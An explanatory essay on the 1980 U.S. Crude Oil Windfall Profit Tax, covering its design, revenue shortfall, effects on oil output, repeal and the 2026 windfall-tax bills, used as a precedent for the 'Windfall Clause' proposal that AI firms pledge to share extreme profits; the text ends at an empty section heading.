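# The 1980 Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax as a precedent for capturing AI windfalls

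## What was the 1980 oil tax, and why did Congress pass it?

The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax was a federal tax on oil from American wells, in force from March 1980 to August 1988. Congress was trying to secure a public share of a very large gain before most of it had arrived, as people now propose to do with AI profits. A windfall is a gain that the recipient neither expected nor did anything extra to earn. The tax raised about a fifth of the forecast amount before Congress repealed it.

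### Price controls and the bargain

From August 1971 to January 1981, the federal government held down the price of most domestic crude oil. The ceilings began as part of President Nixon's general freeze on wages and prices. Most of the freeze lapsed in 1973, but Congress kept the ceilings on oil because Arab exporters stopped shipments to the United States that autumn and the world price quadrupled. In 1978 and 1979, the revolution in Iran cut supplies and the price doubled.

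By 1979 identical barrels of oil were selling at very different prices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* (2006), about 3 million barrels a day of "old" oil, from properties that were producing before 1973, sold for $5.86 a barrel. Another 3 million barrels of "new" oil sold for $13.06. The remaining 2.6 million, mostly from Alaska's North Slope and from very small wells, had no price ceiling and sold for about $18.50. The world price was by then around $24.

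In *The Windfall Profit Tax*, Drapkin and Verleger (1981), who had both worked at the Treasury, blamed the price ceilings for wasteful consumption and unnecessary dependence on imports. Lifting the ceilings, known as decontrol, was the obvious remedy, with the equally obvious objection that it would hand producers an enormous sum. Decontrol was therefore linked to a windfall tax from early on. Nixon proposed such a tax in December 1973, Ford proposed another in January 1975, and Carter proposed one in 1977 equal to the gap between controlled and world prices, but all three proposals failed.

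Carter tried again on April 5 in his *Energy Address to the Nation* (1979). He announced that he would phase out the price ceilings over 28 months, starting June 1, and asked for a tax. Without it, he said, the oil companies would "reap huge and undeserved windfall profits."

A 1975 law already allowed Carter to lift the oil price ceilings without a vote in Congress, and they would have expired by October 1981 in any case. He presumably still needed Congress not to step in and extend them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress mostly disliked decontrol, and many people doubted that it would have gone along without the tax. The usual summary is therefore that Carter got decontrol and Congress got a tax, which is somewhat oversimplified because Carter also wanted the tax. In his *Remarks on Signing Into Law the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act* (1980), he said instead that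 a tax had been realistic only because he had gone ahead with decontrol.

Congress took almost a year to pass the bill. The House version would have raised an estimated $277 billion and the Senate version about $99 billion less. Copulos (1980), in *The Windfall Profits Tax Bill*, an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that negotiators from the two chambers settled on $227.3 billion at their first session, before agreeing on how to raise it. The House passed the final bill 302 to 107, according to Voteview's record of House vote 800 (1980), and the Senate passed it 66 to 31. Carter signed the Act on April 2, 1980. His successor, Ronald Reagan, had campaigned against the tax, but he left it in place when he ended the remaining price controls on January 28, 1981.

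### Congress's reasons

The main argument for the tax was that decontrol would give companies a windfall on oil that was already flowing. A barrel of old oil that sold for about $6 under the price ceiling would sell for about $24 without it, and the company would get the extra $18 without drilling a new well or taking a new risk. Congressional staff estimated that decontrol would add about $1 trillion to the industry's revenues between 1980 and 1990, and more than $400 billion to its profits.

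Economists call income of this kind economic rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. If a company would pump a barrel for $6, anything above $6 is rent. Rent is attractive to tax because a government can in principle take all of it and the company will still pump the barrel. But Drapkin and Verleger thought policymakers applied the idea too loosely to oil. Pressure in a reservoir falls as the oil leaves it, so to keep up the flow a company has to inject water or steam, or drill more wells, and the cost per barrel rises. Some of what looks like rent on an old field is the money that would pay for the field's later, more expensive barrels.

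Supporters of the tax also pointed out that the $24 came from a world price set by the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a cartel of exporting governments. They saw no reason why American producers should collect a cartel's markup. Opponents answered that the country still had to pay the cartel's price to replace a barrel, so that price was the right measure of what a domestic barrel was worth (Gelb, 1981, *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act*).

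Another reason was fairness. Consumers would pay for decontrol, and poor families spend a larger share of their income on energy than rich ones do. Meanwhile, the oil industry had long paid little income tax. The percentage depletion allowance let producers deduct a fixed share of revenue for the exhaustion of a reserve, regardless of what the reserve had cost them. Another provision let them deduct many drilling costs immediately. A trade publication put the major companies' effective tax rate at 8.7% in 1970. By 1980 this argument was weaker than it sounded, because Congress had taken the depletion allowance away from the majors in 1975. The government also wanted the revenue, since it had run a deficit in every year but one since 1961.

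The evidence that the oil industry was unusually profitable is less clear than speeches of the time suggest. After-tax profits at the 20 largest oil companies quintupled between 1972 and 1979. Yet Gelb found that their return on assets averaged 6.56% from 1970 to 1980, slightly below the 6.84% for all manufacturers. The case for the tax therefore rests much more on the gain that decontrol was about to produce than on past profits.

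### The case against

The economist David Meiselman set out the main objections in *The Oil Excise Tax* in October 1979, while the bill was before the Senate. He argued that the tax would act like any other cost of production and so reduce output. The oil industry estimated that decontrol alone would add 2 million barrels a day to American production and that the tax would cancel half of that increase, though government estimates of both effects were generally smaller.

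Meiselman also argued that such a tax makes exploration a worse gamble. Most exploration fails, and investors accept the failures because an occasional strike pays for them. The tax takes a large share of the gains from strikes but gives nothing back for the dry holes. Meiselman also saw no way to tell luck from foresight, which complicates a tax on gains that nobody expected. He quoted testimony by Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, who wished it were possible to tax away past windfalls without leading anyone to expect another such tax. Schelling said it wasn't, because "you cannot forever treat bygones as bygones."

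Schelling's objection holds even if the rent argument is entirely right about old oil and a tax on existing wells leaves their output unchanged. Investors choosing where to drill next will still have seen the government impose such a tax, and they will account for the chance that it does so again. How much weight they give that chance is an empirical question, and neither man estimated it.

Copulos also cited a Congressional Budget Office study of the stricter House bill. The office projected that domestic output in 1990 would be 7.1 million barrels a day under the bill, compared with 7.9 million without a windfall tax. It also projected that ordinary taxes on the industry's new revenue would bring the federal government $197.5 billion through 1990 if Congress did nothing. Some of this criticism did not apply to the law that eventually passed. The House bill would have taxed newly discovered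 oil at 50% to 60% of the price above a threshold, but the Act set the rate at 30%.

### An excise tax, in spite of its name

The 1980 tax was an excise tax, which falls on each unit a firm produces or sells, largely regardless of whether the firm makes money. A profits tax, by contrast, falls on revenue minus costs. The 1980 tax took a percentage of the difference between a barrel's price and a base price that Congress wrote into law, and the base price had no particular relation to the cost of producing the barrel.

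*Historical Perspective* (Tax Notes, 2005) distinguishes the 1980 tax from the excess profits taxes of the two world wars and the Korean War, which were surtaxes on business profits. Congress could have followed that model, but according to a later Justice Department brief, Carter and Congress chose a per-barrel tax over a special tax on the rise in each company's overall net income. The choice matters because an excise tax raises the cost of producing each additional barrel, so producers may leave barely profitable oil in the ground. A tax on pure profit doesn't change that decision, at least in the short run, because a barrel that was profitable before the tax is still profitable after it.

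### Tiers, rates and base prices

Congress tried to limit the damage by varying the rate. It taxed oil heavily where a higher price would bring forth little extra production, and lightly where producers might respond. The categories came mostly from the old price controls. These are the rates in the U.S. Congress's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act of 1980*, with average base prices before any adjustment for inflation:

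| Tier | Type of oil | Rate for majors | Rate for independents | Base price per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most oil from reservoirs in production before 1979 | 70% | 50% | $12.81 |
| 2 | Oil from stripper wells (10 barrels a day or less) and from the National Petroleum Reserve | 60% | 30% | $15.20 |
| 3 | Newly discovered oil, very thick "heavy" oil, and extra oil that producers force out of old fields with steam, gas or chemicals | 30% | 30% | $16.55 |

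Majors were integrated companies that also refined or retailed oil on a large scale. Independents mostly just produced it, and they got the lower rates only on their first 1,000 barrels a day. In 1981 Congress began to cut the rate on newly discovered oil, which eventually fell to 22.5%. It also exempted the independents' stripper oil starting in 1983.

Congress set the tier 1 base price higher than one would expect from the rhetoric about old oil. It used the May 1979 ceiling for new oil, less 21 cents, so a company that had been selling old oil at $5.86 could keep roughly the first $7 of any increase free of the windfall tax. The House bill would have taxed any increase above $5.86.

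Base prices rose every quarter with inflation, and tier 3 base prices rose about 2% a year faster than inflation as a further incentive to find oil. Producers could also subtract the portion of state severance taxes (taxes on extracting oil) that fell on the windfall.

Leaving severance taxes aside, take one barrel of tier 1 oil that a major sold in 1980 at that year's average world price of $32.37. The taxable windfall was $32.37 − $12.81 = $19.56, and the tax was 70% of that, or about $13.69. The company kept $18.68, out of which it still had to meet its costs and its other taxes. An independent would have owed $9.78 on the same barrel. If the barrel had come from a new discovery, either company would have owed about $4.75. (Many real tier 1 barrels paid less than this in 1980, because some of that oil was still under a price ceiling and because inflation was already lifting the base price.)

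By the second quarter of 1988, inflation had raised the tier 1 base price to $19.54, while the average world price that year was $13.25. With no windfall to tax, the company owed nothing on the same barrel. It also got nothing back for the $6.29 shortfall, an asymmetry Meiselman had complained about.

### The cap at 90% of net income

Costs entered the calculation only through a cap on the taxable windfall, which could not exceed 90% of the net income from each barrel. Producers worked out that net income as an average over each property. The law as Congress passed it caps the amount to which the tax rate applies, although later summaries sometimes describe the cap as a limit on the tax itself.

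Suppose that two major oil companies each sell a tier 1 barrel for $32.37, and that one barrel costs $5 to produce and the other $10. Both companies owe $13.69 because the tax is an excise, even though one earned $5 more. Now suppose a third barrel costs $25 to produce, leaving net income of $7.37. The cap limits the taxable amount to 90% of that, or $6.63, so the tax drops to 70% of $6.63, or $4.64. In this example, once costs pass about $10.64 a barrel, the cap turns the excise into what is in effect a 63% tax on net income.

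### Exemptions, collection and the planned end

From the start, the tax exempted five kinds of oil: oil owned by state and local governments, oil owned by schools and medical charities, oil owned by Indian tribes and individuals, oil from much of Alaska, and certain oil that producers sold to finance advanced recovery projects. With the exemptions added later, about a third of domestic production was not subject to the tax by 1985.

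The producer owed the tax, but the first purchaser of the oil, generally a refinery, usually withheld it from the payment, deposited it with the Treasury and filed a quarterly return. The purchaser needed a certificate stating, among other things, the oil's tier, the property it came from, its adjusted base price and whether the producer qualified for a lower rate. Shurtz (1980), in *The Windfall Profit Tax*, points out that "property" had different meanings under the price controls and the net income cap, so companies had to keep an additional set of records. A producer who overpaid because of the cap had to wait until the end of the year for a refund.

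Carter had asked for a permanent tax, but Congress made it temporary and tied its end to the negotiators' revenue target. The phase-out would begin once net receipts since 1980 passed $227.3 billion, but no earlier than January 1988 and in any case no later than January 1991. The tax would then shrink by 3 percentage points a month and disappear after 33 months. Net receipts were collections minus refunds and minus the income tax that the Treasury lost because producers could deduct the windfall tax. Receipts never came close to the target, and Congress repealed the tax before the phase-out began.

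### What the money was for

Carter had wanted the revenue to go into an energy security fund, which would pay for new energy technology, public transport and help for poor households. The Act instead designated 60% for income tax cuts, 25% for aid to low-income families and 15% for energy and transportation. The industry drew attention to the difference between Carter's speeches and the law. *President Carter signs $227 billion excise tax measure*, an *Oil & Gas Journal* report from April 1980, includes a Gulf Oil executive's complaint that only about $34 billion of the total would go to energy development and mass transit.

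Those proportions were a statement of intent that any later Congress was free to ignore, so people who backed the tax to fund buses or solar power had no guarantee of that spending. Gelb explains that the Act set up a separate Treasury account for bookkeeping only. Unless Congress passed further laws to authorize and appropriate the spending, the receipts were spent with the rest of the government's general funds. The one real exception was an authorization of about $3 billion for fiscal year 1981 to help poorer families with heating and cooling bills. Carter acknowledged all this at the signing and presented it as flexibility.

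### The constitutional challenge

In October 1980 a group of independent producers, royalty owners and trade associations challenged the tax in federal court in Wyoming. Their strongest argument was that it violated the Constitution's Uniformity Clause, which requires excise taxes to be "uniform throughout the United States." The Act exempted oil from wells north of the Arctic Circle and in some other remote parts of Alaska, and it used geographic boundaries to define which oil was exempt. The district court agreed that Congress could not define an exemption this way. It also concluded that the exemption was inseparable from the rest of the law, so in 1982 it struck down the entire tax.

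The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983). Justice Powell's opinion held that a tax is uniform if it applies at the same rate wherever the thing being taxed is found, and that Congress has wide latitude to define what it taxes. When Congress uses geography in that definition, courts should look closely for favoritism toward particular states. The justices found none. Congress had heard that an average well in Alaska could cost up to 15 times as much as one elsewhere, and the exemption covered only about 5% of Alaskan production, while more than 80% of the state's oil was taxed.

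## What did the tax raise, and what did it do to oil production?

The official forecast in 1980 was that the tax would raise $393 billion over fiscal years 1980 to 1990. It raised about $80 billion. Receipts peaked at $22 billion in 1982 and fell to $15 million by 1987.

In the table below, the forecasts come from Nason's *Revenue Effects of the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act* (1983), a Congressional Budget Office report, and the other figures come from the Congressional Research Service. Gross revenue is what the tax collected, and net revenue is that amount minus the income tax and federal oil receipts the government lost because of the tax.

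| Fiscal year | Forecast gross ($ billion) | Actual gross ($ billion) | Actual net ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1981 | 21.0 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| 1982 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| 1983 | 35.1 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| 1984 | 37.4 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 1985 | 39.5 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 1986 | 40.9 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| 1987 | 42.5 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 1988 | 44.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1989–90 | 94.8 | −0.1 | under 0.1 |
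| Total | 392.9 | 80.1 | 37.8 |

The rise in 1986 is odd because the oil price collapsed that year. An earlier count by Lazzari, a tax analyst at the Congressional Research Service, gives $7.5 billion for 1985 and $2.3 billion for 1986, which looks more plausible (Lazzari 1987). The two counts have similar totals for the whole period.

### Why the forecast failed

The main cause was the price of oil. When the tax passed, some forecasters expected oil to reach $50 to $60 a barrel by 1985. Instead, the average price of domestic oil peaked at $33.09 in the second quarter of 1981 and fell to $26.04 by the end of 1984, according to Chung's Internal Revenue Service (IRS) article *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1984*. A weak economy and conservation had reduced demand, and foreign oil was plentiful. The price then fell from about $30 in the autumn of 1985 to just over $10 the following summer.

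Revenue from the tax was very sensitive to the oil price because the tax applied only to the part of the price above the base price. According to Chung's totals for the last quarter of 1984, the main group of tier 1 oil taxed at 70% sold for an average of $27.78 a barrel, against a base price of $17.78. The taxable windfall was about $9.60 a barrel after an adjustment for state taxes. At the expected price of $55, it would have been about $37. So half the expected price produced only about a quarter of the expected windfall.

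The inflation adjustment to the base price reduced revenue further. The forecasters presumably allowed for it, since it was in the law, but they also assumed that oil prices would rise faster than inflation.

Congress's changes to the tax mattered much less. Nason estimated that the 1981 rate cuts and exemptions, together with a small 1982 amendment, cost about $1.2 billion in 1983, when revenue fell $19.5 billion short. *Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Oil* (Lazzari 1990) adjusted the original forecast for the tax changes of 1981, 1982 and 1984. The adjustments total about $23 billion through 1989, less than a tenth of the shortfall.

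The Congressional Research Service also lists falling domestic output as a cause. This can't have had much effect before 1986, because the service's production figures imply that output was slightly higher in 1985 than in 1981. A shift toward oil taxed at lower rates probably mattered more. By the end of 1984, a third of the oil on detailed tax returns was in tier 3, which had the lowest rates.

### What the Treasury kept

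Producers could deduct the windfall tax, so each dollar of it reduced a company's income tax by 46 cents at the corporate rate of the time, and the Treasury gained only 54 cents. The government also owned some of the taxed oil. Buyers subtracted the tax from the price they paid for that oil, so the government's lower sales receipts offset the tax it collected on those barrels.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the deduction cost $36.7 billion in income tax and that the government lost $5.5 billion on its own oil. That left about $38 billion in net revenue. Tax returns don't show net revenue, so any figure for it is an estimate. Lazzari's 1987 estimate was nearer $44 billion.

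The deduction doesn't explain why revenue fell short, because the forecasters knew about it and also published a net forecast. The Congressional Research Service gives two versions of that forecast, $223 billion and $175 billion, and doesn't reconcile them. The yearly figures that Nason reprints add up to $222.6 billion, so the $223 billion is the net revenue forecast for fiscal years 1980 to 1990.

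The meaning of the $175 billion is less clear. It may be the same forecast over a shorter period, since Nason's net figures by calendar year add up to $174.9 billion for 1980 to 1988, when the tax was in force. But in the main text of Lazzari's 1990 report, $175 billion is the extra income tax that the government expected from decontrol alone, while in the report's summary it is net windfall tax revenue. Later reports may therefore have copied a labeling mistake. The $223 billion is the safer benchmark, and actual net revenue was 17% of it.

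### Why the tax reduced output

American oil producers could not pass the tax on to their customers, because they sold at a world price and the tax did not apply to imports. A refiner facing a higher price for Texas oil would have bought foreign oil instead. Nason contrasts this with natural gas, where producers could have passed on much more of a similar tax because imports were small and expensive.

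The price producers received therefore fell by the full amount of the tax. Motorists did not pay more for gasoline, but some barrels were no longer worth producing, and imports replaced them.

How many barrels depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in the price producers receive. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% lower price reduces output by 5%. The Congressional Research Service looked at 20 studies, found no reliable consensus, and calculated the loss for 1980 to 1986 under three assumptions:

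| Assumed elasticity | Lost output (million barrels) | Share of domestic output | Share of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 320 | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 795 | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.8 | 1,269 | 4.8% | 12.7% |

These calculations assume how producers would respond to the tax, so they are not evidence of how producers did respond. The report's summary gives the range for lost output as 1.2% to 8.0%, which appears to be a mistake. The detailed estimates put the loss of 1,269 million barrels at 4.8% of output, and 8.0% appears among the totals only as a share of imports.

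### Evidence from California wells

The best evidence on how producers responded comes from Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*. Earlier studies mostly compared national output with the oil price over time, and many found almost no response. But a change in price also changes what producers expect to happen next, and the two effects are hard to separate with this method.

Rao got around this by using the tax's complicated rates. Two wells producing similar oil could face very different taxes because one was in production in 1978 and the other was not. California requires operators to report each well's production every month, and the working-paper version of the study covers about 75,000 onshore wells from 1977 to 1985. Rao calculated the after-tax price for each well in each month, then measured whether a well's output rose or fell as its price changed relative to the prices of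 other wells. This method controls for permanent differences between wells and for anything that affected all wells in a given month, such as news about OPEC.

Producers pumped less oil when the after-tax price fell. In one version of the estimate, an extra dollar in the after-tax price led the average well to produce 8.7 more barrels a month, on a base of about 476. The published elasticities range from 0.295 to 0.371. Few operators shut wells. A 10% drop in the after-tax price raised the shut-in rate by 1.1% at most, so most of the decline in production came from wells that kept pumping, but more slowly. This is reassuring, because reopening a closed well is expensive and its oil may be lost for good. Rao also found no sign that operators moved production from heavily taxed wells to lightly taxed ones.

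On the Congressional Research Service's scale, Rao's elasticities imply a loss of roughly 2% of domestic output from 1980 to 1986. (This is rough arithmetic, and neither source gives the figure.)

The true figure may be higher, because the Congressional Research Service seems to have understated how much the tax reduced producers' prices. In 1981 the tax averaged about $7 per barrel of domestic output, or 21% of a $33 price, but the service's estimates for that year imply a reduction of only about 10%. It apparently subtracted the income tax saving from the $7 but did not subtract income tax from the $33. Rao's method adjusts both for income tax, which leaves the reduction at 21%. With that correction, her elasticities imply a loss of 3% to 4%, and the three estimates in the table would rise in the same proportion.

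California also may not represent the country well. Most of its oil was heavy and costly to extract, so its producers may have been more sensitive to price than producers elsewhere. Rao cites a study by Anderson, Kellogg and Salant that found no response to price on Texas leases from 1990 to 2007. On the other hand, Rao measured only how existing wells responded, so her estimates would not show whether the tax discouraged companies from looking for new oil, which was Meiselman's main worry in 1979.

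Some of the lost output was probably only delayed. A producer who expects a tax to expire has a reason to leave oil in the ground until then, so Rao regards her estimates as an upper bound on the response to a permanent tax. Replying in The American Prospect to critics who cited the lost production, the economist Dean Baker similarly argued that oil left unpumped in the early 1980s could still be pumped later. He also argued that a well-designed windfall tax almost certainly distorts the economy less than income or sales taxes do, which may be true, but the 1980 tax was not especially well designed.

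### Compared with what?

All of these estimates compare decontrol with the tax to decontrol without it. If Congress would have blocked decontrol without the tax, the right comparison is with price controls, and the tax looks much better. A major oil company that sold a tier 1 barrel at the 1980 world price kept $18.68 after the windfall tax, well above the 1979 price ceilings. It had more incentive to produce than under price controls, though less than it would have had without the tax. The Congressional Research Service concluded that decontrol with the tax was probably less distorting than price controls.

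It also noted that producing oil imposes costs on other people, which might justify some tax on production. But the windfall tax was a clumsy way to charge for those costs, because the rate depended on a well's age and owner. The tax also favored refining over drilling, since it applied only when oil left the ground.

### Paperwork and avoidance

The General Accounting Office, the government's auditor, called the tax "perhaps the largest and most complex tax ever levied on a U.S. industry." Anyone with a financial interest in an oil property counted as a producer, including landowners who received royalties, so there were about a million producers. A single property could have hundreds. Some 18,000 operators had to work out each producer's share of the oil and which tax tier the oil belonged to.

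The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, estimated that the tax's paperwork cost about $100 million a year, and a Department of Energy analysis cited that figure in arguing for repeal. If the estimate is right, the paperwork cost less than 1% of what the tax collected in 1982, but more than six times what it collected in 1987.

Big companies could also reduce the tax. Many of them sold crude oil to their own refineries, and the tax depended on the sale price. In NPR's *Oil companies are making billions* (2026), the historian Tyler Priest explains that a company could set a low price on these internal sales and take the profit at the refinery. It is unclear how much revenue the government lost this way. The IRS pursued several companies for allegedly understating prices and claimed around $1 billion from one of them, ARCO.

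### Repeal

Reagan wanted to repeal the tax from the start, but the revenue was hard to give up while deficits were growing. In 1984 the Treasury proposed repealing it in exchange for ending the industry's two main tax breaks, but the proposal was not adopted. Both chambers approved repeal as part of a 1986 debt-limit bill, but negotiators removed it. In 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to add repeal to a trade bill. The House agreed the following spring, and Reagan signed the bill in August 1988.

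By then the industry was in a deep slump, having lost about 130,000 jobs in the year to mid-1986. The tax was raising almost nothing, but companies still had to file the forms. Supporters of repeal also blamed the tax for the country's dependence on foreign oil, whose share of consumption rose from 32% to nearly 38% between 1985 and 1986. That argument was weak for those years, since for most of 1986 the price was too low for much oil to owe any tax, but it was stronger as a warning about what would happen if prices recovered.

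Supporters of keeping the tax repeated the original arguments about rent and the industry's low income taxes. They also made a practical argument, which Lazzari set out in 1987. Keeping the tax would cost little, because the government and the companies had already paid most of the cost of setting up the system and the tax was due to expire within a few years anyway, and it would raise money if the oil price rose again.

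Oil prices rose again in 1990, roughly doubling between June and August, the month Iraq invaded Kuwait. But Lazzari estimated that with oil at $27 a barrel, the old tax would have raised only about $1.5 billion net over the next year. Base prices had kept rising with inflation, so even a doubling of the oil price would have left only a small windfall to tax. Congress therefore gave up very little revenue by repealing the tax, at least in the short run. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress would have repealed it if it had still been raising substantial revenue.

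### The 2026 oil windfall debate

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began in early 2026 drove up oil prices and revived the idea of a windfall profit tax. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's *Big Oil Windfall Profits Tax Act* (2026), which Representative Ro Khanna introduced in the House, would tax each barrel at 50% of the amount by which the current oil price exceeds the 2025 average. It would apply only to companies that produce or import at least 300,000 barrels a day. Representative Brad Sherman's *Iran War Oil Crisis Windfall Profits Tax Act* (2026) would take everything above $75 a barrel until the war ends, the Strait of Hormuz reopens and the price falls below that level. Both bills would return the money to households.

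A third bill would raise the tax on large oil companies' stock buybacks from 1% to 25%. According to E&E News' *Democrats target oil industry stock buybacks*, it had virtually no chance in a Republican Congress. The other two bills presumably faced the same obstacle.

Opponents of the bills have cited the 1980 tax mainly for its effect on production. *We Already Have a Windfall Profits Tax*, a Tax Foundation article by Muresianu, reports that the tax reduced domestic output by 1.2% to 8.0%, repeating the apparent mistake in the Congressional Research Service's summary. Muresianu argues more broadly, much as Meiselman did about lucky strikes and dry holes, that years of very high prices make up for the bad ones, so taxing the good years discourages investment even if each tax is temporary. That argument doesn't depend on the output estimate.

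The economist Tibor Besedeš (2026) replied in *Trump says oil companies are 'making too much money'* that the companies were not investing the windfall anyway. He cited an estimate that the 49 largest would gain about $272 billion, roughly 70% of their annual investment budgets, and noted that their investment had barely changed. This is decent evidence that taxing the 2026 windfall would not have reduced investment that year. It has little bearing on Muresianu's argument, which is about what investors will expect the next time prices are low.

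Whitehouse's office says that the bill avoids two problems with the 1980 tax. It uses an average market price, which no company can manipulate through sales to its own refineries, and it covers imports as well as domestic oil. But a tax that includes imports is more likely to raise prices at the pump, because cheap untaxed imports stopped producers from passing on the 1980 tax. Whitehouse responds that smaller companies, which account for about 70% of domestic production, would be exempt and could undercut the large ones.

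Revenue from the bill would still be hard to forecast because it depends on the price of oil. Whitehouse estimates that the tax would raise about $33 billion a year with oil at $100 a barrel, which is $31 above the 2025 average of $69. In July 2026 oil averaged $84, only $15 above the 2025 average, and at that price the tax would raise about $16 billion a year on the same number of barrels. American oil prices ranged from $68 to $115, according to AP's *Lawmakers propose taxing the war profits of major oil producers* (2026), and at $68 the tax would raise nothing.

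## Should AI firms pledge to share extreme profits, or should governments tax them?

Congress took up the oil tax after the price of oil had risen, when companies knew roughly what they stood to lose. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed agreeing how to share AI profits much earlier, while those profits are still hypothetical. An AI firm would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped firms would agree because a promise about a remote possibility costs little today.

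"The Windfall Clause" defines a windfall as an extremely high annual profit, whether or not anyone expected it. Its rough threshold is 1% of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), which was about $858 billion in 2018. The most profitable company that year, Saudi Aramco, made $111 billion.

### How the pledge would work

What a firm owes depends on its profit before income tax, measured as a share of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as an illustration:

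| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. "The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit. That is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, but if the world has 10 billion people by then, it comes to about $49 per person.

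The thresholds rise with the world economy because AI might make the economy so much larger that a profit that looks extreme now could be ordinary. The 1% bracket is mainly for practice. It is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, and a firm that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

The money would go to one or more "distributors," the other party to the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of distributor open, but the possibilities they sketch include a fund run by experts in fields such as public health and a trust with everyone alive as an equal beneficiary.

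### Could a company legally sign it?

Directors of an American company must act in the company's interest, and shareholders might reasonably object to giving away $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the pledge by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare it to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and he eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them. Paying him that much outright in 2005 would have been absurd, but nobody knew then what the options would be worth.

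To estimate the expected cost, the authors suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they value those payments at $64.9 billion in 2019, and 1% of that is $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in the same dollars. (The authors discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The usual method is to divide by 1.1, which gives about $1.08 billion.)

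The legal argument seems plausible to me only as far as signing goes, since no court has ruled on such a contract.

The paper adds that in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders would probably have only three years after a company signs the pledge to sue over it. A challenge brought after the profits arrived would therefore come too late.

### The case for a tax instead

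O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the objection that governments should tax the windfall instead. They grant that a tax passed by an elected legislature is often more legitimate than a private arrangement, and that firms might comply with it more reliably. In a shorter 2019 paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues went further and wrote that taxation "might be overall preferable."

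The paper favors a pledge partly because it needs the consent of only a few firms, rather than a majority in a legislature. Waiting for the windfall to arrive before taxing it could be a mistake, because the firm would by then have vast resources for lobbying. Yet the paper also argues that firms should sign because public anger might otherwise lead to heavy taxes or expropriation. It acknowledges this tension in a footnote, adding that it is hard to predict which side would win and that the fight itself would be wasteful.

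The better argument for a pledge is that a contract could send money anywhere, including to countries with no power to tax the firm. A national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, and the most successful AI firms will probably be in countries that are already rich. Foreign aid made up only 1.2% of the American federal budget in 2016.

A government could still tax the profits covered by the pledge, so a firm could owe both. The report describes a 21% federal corporate tax and a limit on charitable deductions of 10% of taxable income. Under those rules, a firm in the pledge's top bracket would give away 50 cents of an extra dollar and pay about 19 cents in tax, before any windfall tax.

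O'Keefe and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should supersede the pledge, but a badly designed national tax should not. Because that distinction is hard to write into a contract in advance, a firm would petition for relief after the tax passed, perhaps to an independent international body. Under a simpler version in the 2019 paper, the firm gets relief once the combined burden of the tax and the pledge passes a reasonable threshold. Neither version specifies a suitable rate, so a firm signing today would not know how much it might owe in total.

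The 2020 report does not mention the 1980 oil tax, even in its 385 endnotes. Its closest public precedents are funds such as Norway's, which invests the country's oil wealth for present and future citizens, and contracts that give a city part of the gain if the owner of a subsidized sports team sells it. It also cites an Indian law on corporate social spending. The omission is unfortunate because the oil tax is a large, well-documented case of a government trying to do by law what the report proposes that firms do by contract.

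The report includes an odd precedent from mining. Union Minière, a Belgian company, made huge profits from the Congolese uranium used in the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million francs for social welfare, partly because it feared nationalization. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

### Would firms sign, and would they pay?

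"The Windfall Clause" argues that a firm that signs would gain goodwill, lower political risk and an advantage in hiring. It cites a study that found wages 38% lower at firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility than at firms with a poor one. A pledge would probably earn little of this. The paper calls the pledge a "costly signal" of good intentions, but its legal argument depends on the pledge costing the firm little. As the paper also points out, the firms most willing to sign should be those least likely to earn a windfall, and a firm has more reason to refuse as its own windfall starts to look likely.

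A firm that has signed the pledge could try to avoid paying by booking the profit in a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the pledge to the whole corporate group. The firm could also sell its valuable AI system to a firm that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the sale price as profit. If the system is worth $3 trillion and the pledge takes two-thirds, shareholders keep $1 trillion. They would keep less if the firm sold the system for less than $3 trillion, because the pledge would take its share of the proceeds too.

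That answer works if everyone knows what the system is worth, but less well if the firm sells early at a low price or its best researchers leave to start a company that hasn't signed the pledge. A firm can also keep its reported profit down by spending heavily. The pledge could instead be based on the firm's stock market value, which managers are reluctant to depress, but then a firm might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

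### A trigger that may come too late

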